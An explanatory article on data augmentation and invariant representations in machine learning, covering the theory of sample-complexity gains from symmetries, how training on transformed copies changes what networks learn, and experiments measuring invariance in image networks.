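# Data augmentation, invariant representations and learning from few examples

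## What are data augmentation and invariance?

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on randomly altered copies of its data, usually with the original's label left unchanged. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is mirrored or slightly darkened, so one labelled photograph can provide several training examples. The hope is that the model learns to give the same answer for every version, a property called invariance. Practitioners use augmentation because labelled data is expensive and small datasets produce unreliable models. It is less clear how much new data augmentation can replace, or what happens when a model has been trained to ignore a difference that turns out to matter.

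### Examples, labels and representations

A training example is one item that a model learns from, such as a photograph. It often comes with a label, the answer that a person has attached to it ("cat"). A neural network takes in the photograph as a grid of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, and the last layer produces a prediction of the label. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until the predictions mostly match the labels. The network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that it computes from the input and then uses to make its prediction.

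Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs from Flickr and image search engines. In tables of results, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. Paid online workers voted on whether each picture showed the intended object, and the organisers found five errors when they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand.

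Researchers usually measure the quality of a representation with a linear probe. They freeze the network's weights and train a simple classifier on its output. For each class, the classifier multiplies every output number by a learned weight and adds up the results, then predicts the class with the highest total. The classifier is deliberately weak. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) argues that a linear classifier can do little by itself, so a good score has to come from the representation.

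In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put probes at many depths of ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned the ImageNet classes. A probe after the first of its 16 main blocks misclassified 94% of unseen photographs, and a probe after the last block misclassified 31%. By a theorem of information theory, a later layer cannot hold more information about the photograph than an earlier one. The later layers discard some of that information and put the rest into a form that is easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion shown both as a page of raw computer code and as a picture, where the code contains more information but only the picture would help somebody facing the lion.

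### Generalisation and overfitting

A network generalises when it does well on examples outside its training set. LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, trained an early network called LeNet-5 on 60,000 handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.35% of those digits and 0.95% of 10,000 new ones. Some gap of this kind is normal. A network overfits when it fits chance features of its training set. The classic symptom is a training error that keeps falling while the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. LeCun et al. call this symptom very common, though LeNet-5 did not show it. The extreme case of overfitting is memorisation. Alain and Bengio cite a demonstration that very large networks can fit ImageNet photographs with random labels, where there is nothing to learn except which picture got which label.

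All this assumes that the new examples resemble the old ones. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) describes a digit-reading competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organised. Many entrants had error rates below 1% on digits they had held back from the training data, but did much worse in the competition. Census workers had written the training digits, while "uncooperative high school students" had written the test digits. Such a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

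### What each transformation imitates

A nuisance factor is something that varies in the input but does not affect the answer, such as the lighting when the task is to identify the object in a photograph. Most common augmentations are simple imitations of one or two nuisance factors. The augmentation settings in *Pixel-Precise Explainable Stress Indexing* (2026), a project on measuring disease in crop leaves, give an idea of how large these changes are.

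Rotation imitates a tilted camera or a leaf that hangs at another angle. The leaf project rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees either way. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) also uses rotation to imitate a change of viewpoint, but this works only partly, because rotating a photograph of a car cannot show the car's other side. Flipping mirrors the picture and imitates an object that faces the other way. The leaf project flipped pictures both left to right and top to bottom, each with a probability of one half, which suits leaves better than street scenes.

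Crop and resize cuts out a random rectangle and enlarges it to the original image size. The object appears larger and in a different place, perhaps with a part missing, much as if the photographer had stood closer or something had blocked the view. The leaf crops kept between 70% and 100% of the original scale.

*An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) defines colour distortion, or colour jitter, as a random change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. It imitates differences in light and, for leaves, in pigment. The leaf researchers multiplied brightness by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 to cover the range of natural sunlight. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, imitating a moving object or a shaken camera. Noise adds a small random amount to the pixels, imitating a poor sensor.

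A program usually applies several of these changes together and draws new random settings each time a picture comes up, so the network hardly ever receives the same grid of numbers twice. Whoever chooses the changes has to know which ones are harmless. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) warns that augmentation which skews the true distribution of the data brings the overfitting back. The label also has to stay correct. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, and LeCun and colleagues found among their postal digits that a bad cut through a 7 can leave something that looks like a 1.

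### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Suppose a cat detector outputs yes or no for a photograph, and a cat locator draws a box around the cat in the same photograph. If the picture is shifted so that the cat sits 40 pixels further to the right, the detector's answer should stay the same. A detector whose answer doesn't change when the picture is shifted is invariant to shifts. The locator's box should move 40 pixels to the right with the cat. This is called equivariance, which means that the output changes in a predictable way when the input is transformed. If f is the program, x is the picture and g is the transformation, invariance means f(gx) = f(x) and equivariance means f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right-hand side is the matching change to the output.

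Both kinds of task are common. The ImageNet challenge had one contest for naming the object in a photograph and another, on the same photographs, for naming it and drawing a box around it. The leaf study's labels were maps that marked regions of each picture, so turning a picture meant turning its map by the same angle.

Testing only whether a network can name what is in an image can miss how well its representation keeps track of position. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares two image networks of similar size from the same research line. The older one, DINOv2, scored 89.7% at naming what is in ImageNet photographs, and the newer one scored 90.2%. The gap was larger on a test that requires a label for every pixel of a scene, where the older network scored 48.8 out of 100 and the newer one 54.9.

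The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that a given set of transformations can produce. The orbit of a photograph under quarter-turns has four members, the picture turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A picture with rotational symmetry has a smaller orbit. A capital S looks the same upside down, so it has only two versions, and a plain disc has one. An invariant program gives the same output for every member of an orbit.

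This suggests a simple way to make a program invariant, which is to average its outputs over the orbit. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) treats this orbit average formally. Suppose a cat detector gives the four versions of a photograph the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The detector is not invariant, but the average score, 0.6, is, because starting from the upside-down picture gives the same four scores in a different order. Unlike quarter-turns, which another turn can undo, crops and blur destroy pixels and cannot be undone, but the word "orbit" is still useful for the versions they produce.

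When the changes are gradual, the orbit is continuous. LeCun and colleagues describe an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where gradually distorting a character traces out a curve. Two slightly misaligned copies of the same digit can lie far apart in that space, so a program that compares images pixel by pixel will treat them as quite different. An invariant representation should remove this error.

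### Three senses of "few examples"

Researchers who write about learning from few examples may have any of three situations in mind, and augmentation has a different job in each.

In one kind of learning from few examples, labels are scarce but raw data is not. Researchers first train a network on a huge number of pictures without class labels, then fit a classifier to its representation using a small labelled set. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trains networks on pictures paired with text, then fits linear probes with as few as 10 or 25 labelled pictures per class. On ImageNet, 10 per class comes to 10,000 labels, less than 1% of the full set. The first stage can also work without text. Siméoni and colleagues chart linear-probe results on ImageNet over the years and find that networks trained on pictures alone have caught up with those that learned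 from labels or captions.

Few-shot learning in the strict sense concerns new classes. In the usual setup, described in *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (2024), a model has many labelled examples of some "base" classes and must then recognise new classes from K labelled examples of each. K is most often 1 or 5, according to *Where, How, and When* (2026). A test with five new classes and one example of each is called "5-way 1-shot", and random guessing would be right one time in five. Training often uses many small tasks that imitate the test, each with a few classes and a few pictures from the base set. The hope is that whatever invariance the model has learned on the base classes will also hold for the new ones.

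In the remaining case, the dataset is small from the start and there is no other data to draw on. LeCun and colleagues were in this position with 7,064 postal digits, and wrote that they were "starved for training data". They also had trouble measuring progress, because a 3% error rate on their 2,007 test digits meant about 60 mistakes, too few for a precise estimate. Augmentation can enlarge the training set in such a case, but it doesn't add test examples.

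### Early history

The main ideas date from the 1990s. *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms* (Becker and Hinton, 1992) showed that a network could learn without labels. Small modules received neighbouring patches of an image and were trained to produce matching outputs, on the assumption that the patches had a common cause. The network learned to detect depth in patterns of random dots without prior knowledge of a third dimension.

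Handwriting researchers were meanwhile altering labelled data. In their 1995 comparison, LeCun and colleagues randomly shifted, scaled, rotated and skewed digits, and noted that their choice of distortions built some of their knowledge about characters into the training. In a cleaner experiment three years later, LeCun et al. added 540,000 distorted digits to their 60,000 originals and trained LeNet-5 for the same number of steps as before. The test error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, which is about 15 fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits. This is a modest gain, since the uncertainty in each figure is about 0.1 percentage points.

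The gain mattered much more for AlexNet, whose success on ImageNet in 2012 Siméoni and colleagues treat as the start of the deep learning revolution. Its designers cut random patches of 224 by 224 pixels from pictures of 256 by 256 and mirrored them, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another. Without this the network overfitted badly, which would have forced them to build a much smaller one. Methods such as SimCLR (2020), which trains a network without labels to produce matching representations for two altered copies of the same picture, combined the two lines of work.

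## Why should invariance let a learner manage with fewer examples?

Children can learn to recognise a new kind of object from a handful of examples, while ImageNet supplies more than a thousand labelled photographs per class. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, attributed much of this gap to transformations. Two photographs of the same car usually differ because the car is nearer, further to the left, turned or lit from another side. A learner that starts from raw pixels has to learn from examples that these differences don't matter. Anselmi and colleagues conjectured that a representation that already ignored them would greatly reduce the sample complexity, meaning the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, perhaps to one example per class in the best case.

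Almost by definition, invariance reduces the number of examples needed to identify one particular object. Pictures of the same face differ only in pose, expression or viewing conditions, so a representation that removes those differences makes the pictures match. The benefit is less obvious for categories such as vehicles, whose members also differ in shape. A hatchback doesn't match a lorry even when both are perfectly aligned.

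### Cars against aeroplanes

To see how much of the difficulty of naming an object's category comes from transformations, Anselmi's group rendered pictures of cars and aeroplanes from 3D models, which let them control exactly how each object appeared. In the "unrectified" pictures, the object's position and size and the direction of the light varied, and the object could be turned about any axis, so an aeroplane might appear from the side or nose-on. In the "rectified" pictures, all of these were the same for every object.

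The classifier was very simple. It compared each new picture with every training picture, pixel by pixel, and copied the label of the one that correlated best. The researchers ran 100 trials with different splits of the images, testing the classifier on 74 randomly chosen pictures each time.

With rectified pictures, the classifier reached good accuracy from one training picture per class, but with unrectified pictures it was still close to chance after 20 per class. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the transformations must account for the difference.

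Cars and aeroplanes have very different outlines, however, and two breeds of dog would probably remain hard to tell apart even if every dog held the same pose. Rectifying the pictures also required knowing the exact pose and lighting of every object, including those in the test set. The experiment therefore shows how much a learner could gain from invariance in a favourable case, but not how it could become invariant.

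Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, consider an object that fills a small square somewhere in a larger picture with a plain background. Suppose the picture has 200 by 200 pixels and the object 20 by 20. A linear classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of dimensions the pictures occupy. They occupy 40,000 dimensions if the object can be anywhere, but 400 if every object is first moved to the centre, so the classifier then needs about 100 times fewer examples. This comparison favours invariance, because a linear classifier on raw pixels is a poor choice for objects that move about. Small deformations would also raise the number of dimensions far less than shifts do.

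### How stored templates make one view enough

The 2014 paper also proposes a way for a learner to become invariant by itself, part of a theory later named i-theory. The orbit average described in the previous section needs all the transformed versions of an object, but a learner that has seen a new object once has only one, so the paper proposes transforming objects the learner has already seen.

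The argument relies on the dot product, which measures how alike two pictures are by multiplying their matching pixels and adding up the results. Turning both pictures by the same angle leaves the dot product unchanged. So turning a new picture and comparing it with an old one gives the same number as leaving the new picture alone and turning the old one the opposite way. In symbols, ⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩, where I is the new picture, t is the old one (the "template"), g is the transformation and g⁻¹ is its reverse.

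A toy case with four-pixel pictures shows how storing rotated versions of a template helps. If the pixels are listed clockwise from the top left, a clockwise quarter-turn moves every number one place along the list. The learner has seen the template (2, 1, 0, 0) turn, and has also stored the other three versions, (0, 2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 2). The dot products of a new picture, (5, 3, 1, 0), with the four stored versions are 13, 7, 2 and 5. If the same picture had arrived after a quarter-turn, as (0, 5, 3, 1), the products would have been 5, 13, 7 and 2. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so a learner that ignores the order gets an invariant "signature" from a single view of the new picture.

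Some ways of ignoring the order lose more information than others. The average of the four products is 6.75, but the picture (9, 0, 0, 0) has products of 18, 0, 0 and 9, which have the same average. The histograms of the products differ, so they distinguish the two pictures. Anselmi and colleagues call this ability to distinguish pictures selectivity. A useful representation needs it as well as invariance, because a program that gives the same output for every picture is perfectly invariant. They prove that for transformations such as rotations in the plane, two pictures have identical histograms for all possible templates only if one is a transformed version of the other. A limited number of templates can distinguish pictures approximately, and that number has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of pictures to be distinguished.

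The templates need no labels and may be unrelated to the new object. The 2015 paper compares a stored set of versions to a "movie" of an object undergoing transformations. Once a learner has some of these movies, it can compute a signature from one labelled picture of a new object and later recognise that object the other way up. In effect, the learner augments its old data and reuses the result on new data.

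The method is exact only for reversible changes to the image itself, which excludes turning a car to show its other side. Anselmi and colleagues show that approximate invariance is still possible for changes like turning the car if the templates resemble the new object, so familiar faces help with new ones. They suggest that the visual cortex works this way, with some cells computing the dot products and others pooling them. Whether trained networks carry invariance over to new classes in the same way is an empirical question covered in a later section.

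### How large the gain is

The mathematics is clearest when the transformations form a group, meaning that each one can be undone and doing any two in a row gives another member of the set. For example, the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of size 4. Mathematicians write the size of a group G as |G|.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value of a new input from its similarity to the training examples and penalizes overly complicated answers. They compared the ordinary version with one whose measure of similarity treats all members of an orbit as the same input. For a finite group G, the invariant version with n examples has the same error as the ordinary version with n × |G| examples. They also proved that no other method can improve on this by more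 than a constant factor.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 labelled microscope pictures of cells, and the label doesn't depend on how the slide was turned. Invariance to quarter-turns makes the 1,000 pictures count for about 4,000. If mirror images are also equivalent, the symmetry group has eight members and the pictures count for about 8,000.

This does not mean that the error falls by a factor of four. The theorem gives an error proportional to

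(1 / (n × |G|)) ^ (s / (s + d/2)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input and s measures how smooth the true function is. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3, and four times as many effective examples reduce the error to about 40% of what it was.

One way to understand the factor is that an invariant function's values on a quarter of the input space determine its values on the rest. The learner can map every example into that quarter, which 1,000 examples cover as densely as 4,000 would cover the whole space. The proof makes this exact by counting the weights the learner has to estimate. A function on a circle, for instance, is a weighted sum of waves. If the function must have equal values at mirrored points, only about half of the waves can contribute, so there are about half as many weights to estimate. For a group of size |G|, about 1/|G| of the weights remain.

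Rotations by any angle form an infinite group, and invariance to them lowers d, the dimension of the problem. For example, three points in space have nine coordinates. If only the size and shape of the triangle matter, shifts remove three of these and rotations another three. The three that remain could be the lengths of the sides. For a function with smoothness s = 5, the formula above implies that a learner that ignores the symmetry needs about 79 times as many examples to cut its error tenfold, while the invariant learner needs about 20 times as many. Unlike the fixed factor for a finite group, this advantage keeps growing as the target accuracy rises.

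Tahmasebi and Jegelka calculate that invariance to shifts multiplies the effective sample size by the number of pixels, so one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would count as 50,176 photographs. The factor is this large partly because the comparison is with a learner that does not account for shifts at all. The full factor also applies only to large samples, as Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) show for a similar method in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*. With few examples, a learner can pick up only coarse patterns, and many of these are already symmetric. A constant function, the coarsest of all, is invariant to everything. Building in the symmetry therefore rules out less than it would among fine patterns.

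Their simulations show the same delay. The inputs were lists of 12 numbers, and the allowed transformations shifted numbers within blocks. Blocks of two give 64 transformations, and blocks of six give 36. The group of 64 has the larger eventual gain, but its improvement took more examples to appear. The improvement factor in the theorems is therefore least reliable for small datasets.

Crops and small distortions do not form groups, but Bietti and colleagues extend their analysis to functions that are only nearly invariant, and to sets of small local rearrangements. For 100 pixels, one such set has at least 10²³ members, far more than the 100 possible shifts. Both the set and the gain from it grow exponentially with the number of pixels, though the gain is smaller than the size of the set.

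### The curse of dimensionality remains

Even with a gain like this, the number of examples needed to learn a function can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. If we know only that the function never changes too abruptly, the error with n examples in d dimensions falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d+1)), according to Bietti and colleagues. With 19 dimensions the exponent is −1/10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples.

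A learner that is invariant to four rotations needs one million examples to reach an error that would otherwise take four million. Halving that error still takes about a billion. Bietti and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, error cannot fall at a faster rate as examples are added, so learning from few examples requires some further regularity in the problem. They suggest that this regularity may come from local or hierarchical structure, which deep networks may be able to exploit.

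### The symmetry has to be real, and somebody has to know it

All these results assume that the right answer is the same across the whole orbit, and that the learner's designer knows which transformations to include. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports a small experiment on what happens when these assumptions don't hold. Adly scattered points over a ring and labelled them in alternating sectors, so that the pattern repeated up to 12 times in a full turn, then counted how many training points a small network needed to label 80% of unseen points correctly.

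When the network averaged its output over the correct rotations, each doubling of the number of rotations multiplied the saving in data by about 2.4, where theory predicts 2. That estimate is very uncertain, because the more cautious of Adly's two analyses is compatible with no effect, and a repeat with finer steps in the number of training points gave a negative figure. A control gave a clearer result. A network that averaged over equally many rotations by the wrong angles needed more data than one with no symmetry built in.

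Adly also trained a network on rotated copies but gave it each test point in only one orientation. This network never reached 80% in cases where the invariant one did. When Adly also averaged over rotations at test time, the network matched the invariant one exactly, because it had averaged over rotations during training too and the two were now doing the same computation. The comparison shows that training on transformed copies does not by itself guarantee an invariant predictor.

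Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, ask when adding transformed copies to the training set helps. They start from a case like the one above, with k upright photographs and n possible rotations. A flexible model can label each of the n × k rotated photographs independently, whereas an invariant model chooses only k labels. If the model can fit both the photographs and their copies, augmentation reduces the number of examples it needs, though other algorithms can reduce it further.

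Augmentation can do harm when the copies never occur in reality and the model cannot fit them along with the originals. In an extreme case, adapted from an example by Shao and colleagues, every rule the model can represent gives a photograph and its upside-down copy opposite labels. One of these rules may be right about every upright photograph. But after augmentation with upside-down copies, every rule gets exactly one picture of each pair wrong, so all the rules have the same training error and the learner can no longer find the good one. They prove that in such cases the best algorithm has to keep track of which pictures are originals, whereas ordinary augmentation mixes them with the copies.

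### How many transformations are enough

A group of four rotations is easy to apply in full, but many groups are too large for that. Ten points whose order does not matter, for instance, can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways. In practice, people use a random selection.

Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove that a selection can recover the whole statistical gain. They study projection estimators, which write the unknown function as a weighted sum of r fixed basic functions and estimate the weights from averages over the data. Let r_inv be the number of weights that remain if the function has to be invariant, and let |S| be the number of transformations picked at random. Up to constant factors, the error is

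r_inv / n + r / (n × |S|).

The term r_inv/n is the error that would remain with full augmentation, and r/(n × |S|) is the extra error from using only a selection. Suppose the ten-point problem has r = 10,000, r_inv = 100 and n = 100,000 examples. Without augmentation the error is about 0.1, and with all 3,628,800 rearrangements it is 0.001. Ten random rearrangements bring it to 0.011, and 100 bring it to 0.002. Using more than 100 can remove at most another 0.001. In general, the selection needs about r/r_inv transformations to bring the error down to about twice that of full augmentation, however large the group is.

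That number is not always small. For a finite group and a rich set of functions, r/r_inv approaches |G|, by the same counting argument that gave the factor of |G|. With four rotations, a learner may well need all four. The saving is large when the group is far larger than the number of weights the learner has to estimate.

Exact invariance takes much more computation. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the set of functions is rich enough, only averaging over the entire group achieves it. The cat detector from the previous section scored the four versions of a photograph 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Averaging over only three successive quarter-turns gives 0.6 for the upright photograph, 0.5 after a quarter-turn, 0.63 after a half-turn and 0.67 after three quarter-turns. These averages vary much less than the original scores, but they are still not equal.

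Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that exact symmetry takes a number of transformations proportional to the size of the group, while approximate symmetry takes a number proportional to the logarithm of that size. The difference between the two numbers therefore widens as the group grows. In their example, averaging over 5 random rotations out of a possible 100 makes a lopsided function nearly round.

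Most training programs draw new random transformations at every step. In a follow-up paper, *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) show that a learner can instead draw one random set before training and reuse it throughout. Under certain smoothness conditions, training still reaches a point where small changes to the weights would barely improve the fully augmented objective. If ε is the tolerance for "barely", the fixed set needs on the order of log|G|/ε² transformations, while the standard guarantee for fresh draws requires on the order of 1/ε⁴. For the ten-point problem with ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 1,500 draws against 10,000. The fixed set doesn't necessarily reduce computation, because the learner has to process every transformation in it at every step. Random rotations are easy to draw, so the result is most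 useful where valid transformations are hard to find.

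## How does training on transformed copies change what a network learns?

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. If the prediction is p and the correct answer is y, a common choice is the squared loss, (p − y)². Without augmentation, the training program looks for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. With augmentation, it averages over the transformed copies too. This augmented loss is

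(1/n) Σᵢ E_g [ L(w, g xᵢ) ],

where w stands for the weights, xᵢ is one of the n training examples, L is the loss, and E_g is the average over the random transformations g.

The program never computes this average in full. At each step it adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on a few randomly transformed examples. Chen, Dobriban and Lee show in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that, on average, these random steps match gradient descent on the augmented loss.

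Training on transformed copies averages the loss over the copies, whereas averaging the outputs would make the network invariant by construction. The cat detector scored the four quarter-turns of a photograph 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. If the correct answer is 1, the squared losses are 0.01, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.16, so the augmented loss is 0.195. Averaging the scores first would give 0.6, with a loss of 0.16. The difference, 0.035, is the variance of the four scores. With squared loss, the augmented loss always equals the loss of the average score plus the variance of the scores. Training on copies therefore pushes the average towards the right answer and the individual scores towards one another, but it does not force the variance to zero.

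### Less dependence on chance

A training set is a random sample, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging over each example's orbit, the set of all its transformed copies, removes part of this randomness.

Suppose the pictures are microscope slides of cells, which are equally likely to arrive in any of four orientations. For some unfinished model, the loss on one slide might be 0.01, 0.25, 0.36 or 0.16, depending on how a technician happened to place it. The orbit average is 0.195 in every case. Averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged, because all orientations are equally common, but it removes the luck of the placement. If f(X) is any quantity computed from a picture X, such as its loss, and f̄(X) is the average of that quantity over the orbit, then

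Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[ Var_g f(gX) ].

The last term is the typical spread within an orbit. Augmentation removes this spread but leaves the differences between orbits. If f is already invariant, this term is zero and augmentation gives no benefit.

The proof requires the transformed pictures to be as common in reality as the originals. This is plausible for slides but false for cat photos turned upside down. When the assumption fails, averaging still removes the spread within orbits, but it also shifts the expected loss, because the model trains partly on pictures that rarely occur in reality. Whether augmentation helps then depends on which effect is larger.

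Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, derive an upper limit on the gap between training error and test error. The limit depends on the strength of the transformations, measured as the greatest distance that any of them can move an input. Stronger transformations reduce the part of the limit that comes from the model's dependence on individual training examples, but increase the parts that come from unrealistic copies and from the particular transformations drawn. Moderate strength is therefore best in their analysis, though practitioners cannot use a limit of this kind to work out how many degrees to rotate a given set of pictures.

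### Averaged features and a penalty on variation

The split into an average and a variance is exact for squared loss. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, show that it holds approximately for other smooth losses. They study a linear classifier on top of fixed features, a feature being one of the numbers in a representation. For small transformations, the augmented loss is roughly

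loss on the averaged features + ½ × c × variance of the output across copies,

where c measures how sharply the loss curves.

The first term replaces each picture's features with their average over all its copies. Suppose a feature is +1 when a cat faces left and −1 when it faces right. Under random mirroring, its average is zero for every cat, so the classifier can't use it. The second term penalises weights that make the output vary from copy to copy. This is a form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated models. For the usual losses, the penalty depends on how the inputs change under the transformations but not on their labels.

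Dao and colleagues tested the first term on MNIST, the handwritten digits from the LeNet-5 experiments, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. They rotated the test pictures at random to make the task harder. On MNIST, a classifier with fixed features got 96.1% of the digits right without augmentation and 97.6% after training on copies rotated by up to 15 degrees. Averaging the features, without training on copies, also gave 97.6% and took 54 seconds, compared with 220 for training on the copies. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 39.4% without augmentation, 45.3% with it and 45.2% with feature averaging. For classifiers of this type, feature averaging therefore accounts for nearly the whole gain.

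A network that learns its own features behaves differently. Training the digit network LeNet on CIFAR-10 with only the averaging term gave a result very close to training without augmentation. The researchers suggest that the variance penalty may account for most of augmentation's effect in such networks. The layer where the averaging happens also matters. Using the approximation at LeNet's first layer gave little or no gain over training without augmentation, whereas using it at a later layer could keep 92% of the gain while reducing computation by 30%.

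### Noise as a penalty on large weights

In 1995 Chris Bishop published *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, which Dao and colleagues cite as an early demonstration that noisy inputs regularise a model. In a linear model, Tikhonov regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every input has the same effect under squared loss, because the noise changes the output by a random amount whose variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and that variance adds directly to the expected loss.

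A model with two inputs shows the effect on learning. Let the input be x = (1, 1) and the correct answer 1, and let the model predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Without noise, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training that starts from zero weights would settle on (0.5, 0.5), because both weights receive identical adjustments. Now add noise of variance 1 to the second input. The expected loss becomes

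(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂².

At (0.5, 0.5) this is 0.25, and at (0, 1) it is 1. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 bring it to zero, so the model learns to rely on the first input and ignore the noisy one. It learns this without any label marking the second input as unreliable, because the random changes increase the loss whenever that input has a nonzero weight.

This works well because the first input contains everything the model needs. If both inputs receive noise of variance 1, the best weights are (⅓, ⅓), and the model answers ⅔ where the correct answer is 1. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to both inputs but also introduces a systematic error.

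Adding noise differs from applying a symmetry such as rotation. Rotating a randomly oriented microscope slide produces another equally typical slide, but adding noise to a picture always makes it noisier. Because noise smooths the model but cannot leave the data distribution exactly unchanged, Chen and colleagues treat it separately from their group theory.

### Which features the network learns first

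These accounts describe the solution that training is meant to reach. But a network with enough weights can fit its training set in many ways, and the solution it reaches depends on the order in which it learns features. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that augmentation works largely by changing this order.

In their example, a network learns to detect cows from photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The network may learn to detect grass instead and memorise the few cows that stand in a desert. If the pictures are black and white, grass is mainly a fine texture, so blurring makes it hard to detect and the cow's shape becomes the easier clue. If most cows in the photographs face right, the network may learn to detect only right-facing cows and memorise the rest. Adding mirrored copies makes the two directions equally common.

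Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a small two-layer network. In their model, each picture contains one of several useful features and a patch of strong random noise unique to that picture. The network can get a training picture right by learning its useful feature or by memorising its noise. It learns a feature at a speed that depends on the share of pictures containing that feature, and it memorises one picture's noise at a speed proportional to the noise's strength divided by the number of pictures.

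Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, of which 91% contain a common feature and 1% contain each of nine rare ones. If the noise strength is 30 in the relevant units, then, ignoring constants, the network memorises pictures at a speed of 30/1,000, or 0.03. It learns the common feature faster than this, at 0.91, but each rare feature more slowly, at 0.01, so it memorises the 90 rare pictures before it learns their features. Its training error is then zero, which leaves little to drive further learning, and it is wrong nearly half the time on new pictures with rare features.

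Now suppose that augmentation can turn each feature into any of the others, as mirroring turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one. The training set grows to 10,000 pictures, and each feature appears in 10% of them. Memorising slows to 0.003, while the network learns every feature at the faster speed of 0.1 and classifies nearly all new pictures correctly. The theorem assumes that augmentation balances the features perfectly, and it holds only for a particular length of training.

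To test the idea on real photographs, the researchers added a misleading clue to some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures of cats and dogs. The clue was a fixed row of random pixel values, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row. Moving the row up or down by as much as two pixels on each pass through the training data improved test accuracy, even though its position still indicated the label. The cats and dogs themselves didn't change, so the improvement can't have come from seeing more varied animals, but from the clue becoming harder to learn.

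In another test, Shen and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 distinct pictures and one altered copy of each. It did nearly as well as a network trained on 50,000 distinct pictures. They point out that a single fixed copy is unlikely to teach invariance. The result would also fit the view that augmentation just adds data, but a further experiment on artificial data counts against that view. Adding examples of the most common kind to a balanced training set often left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

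### What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for invariance directly by comparing a network's internal activity for a picture and for a transformed copy. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) computes two scores from 0 to 1 for each layer. The equivariance score is high if a linear formula can match the copy's activity with the original's. The invariance score is high only if the two already line up without such a formula.

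In one experiment, two versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained only on the original pictures, and the other also on copies turned by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 5% and rescaled by up to 10%. Augmentation raised the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, and the equivariance score in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. Both scores rose, although an invariant layer discards position and so might be expected to be less equivariant. When both scores are low, a small turn has changed the activity in a way that no linear formula can undo, and training on copies seems to make the response more orderly in general.

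Still, 0.41 is far below 1, and the test used the same kinds of transformation as the training. Invariance builds up gradually with depth. In ordinary ResNet-18 training, the early layers scored about 0.95 for equivariance and 0.11 for invariance, and this pattern was stable after roughly 10 of the 200 passes through the data.

The effect of augmentation also depends on the task. Lin and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of a scene, which requires keeping track of position. Augmentation raised invariance from 0.09 to 0.18 at the network's narrowest point. In the first layer that rebuilds the full-size map, it mainly raised equivariance, from about 0.44 to 0.63.

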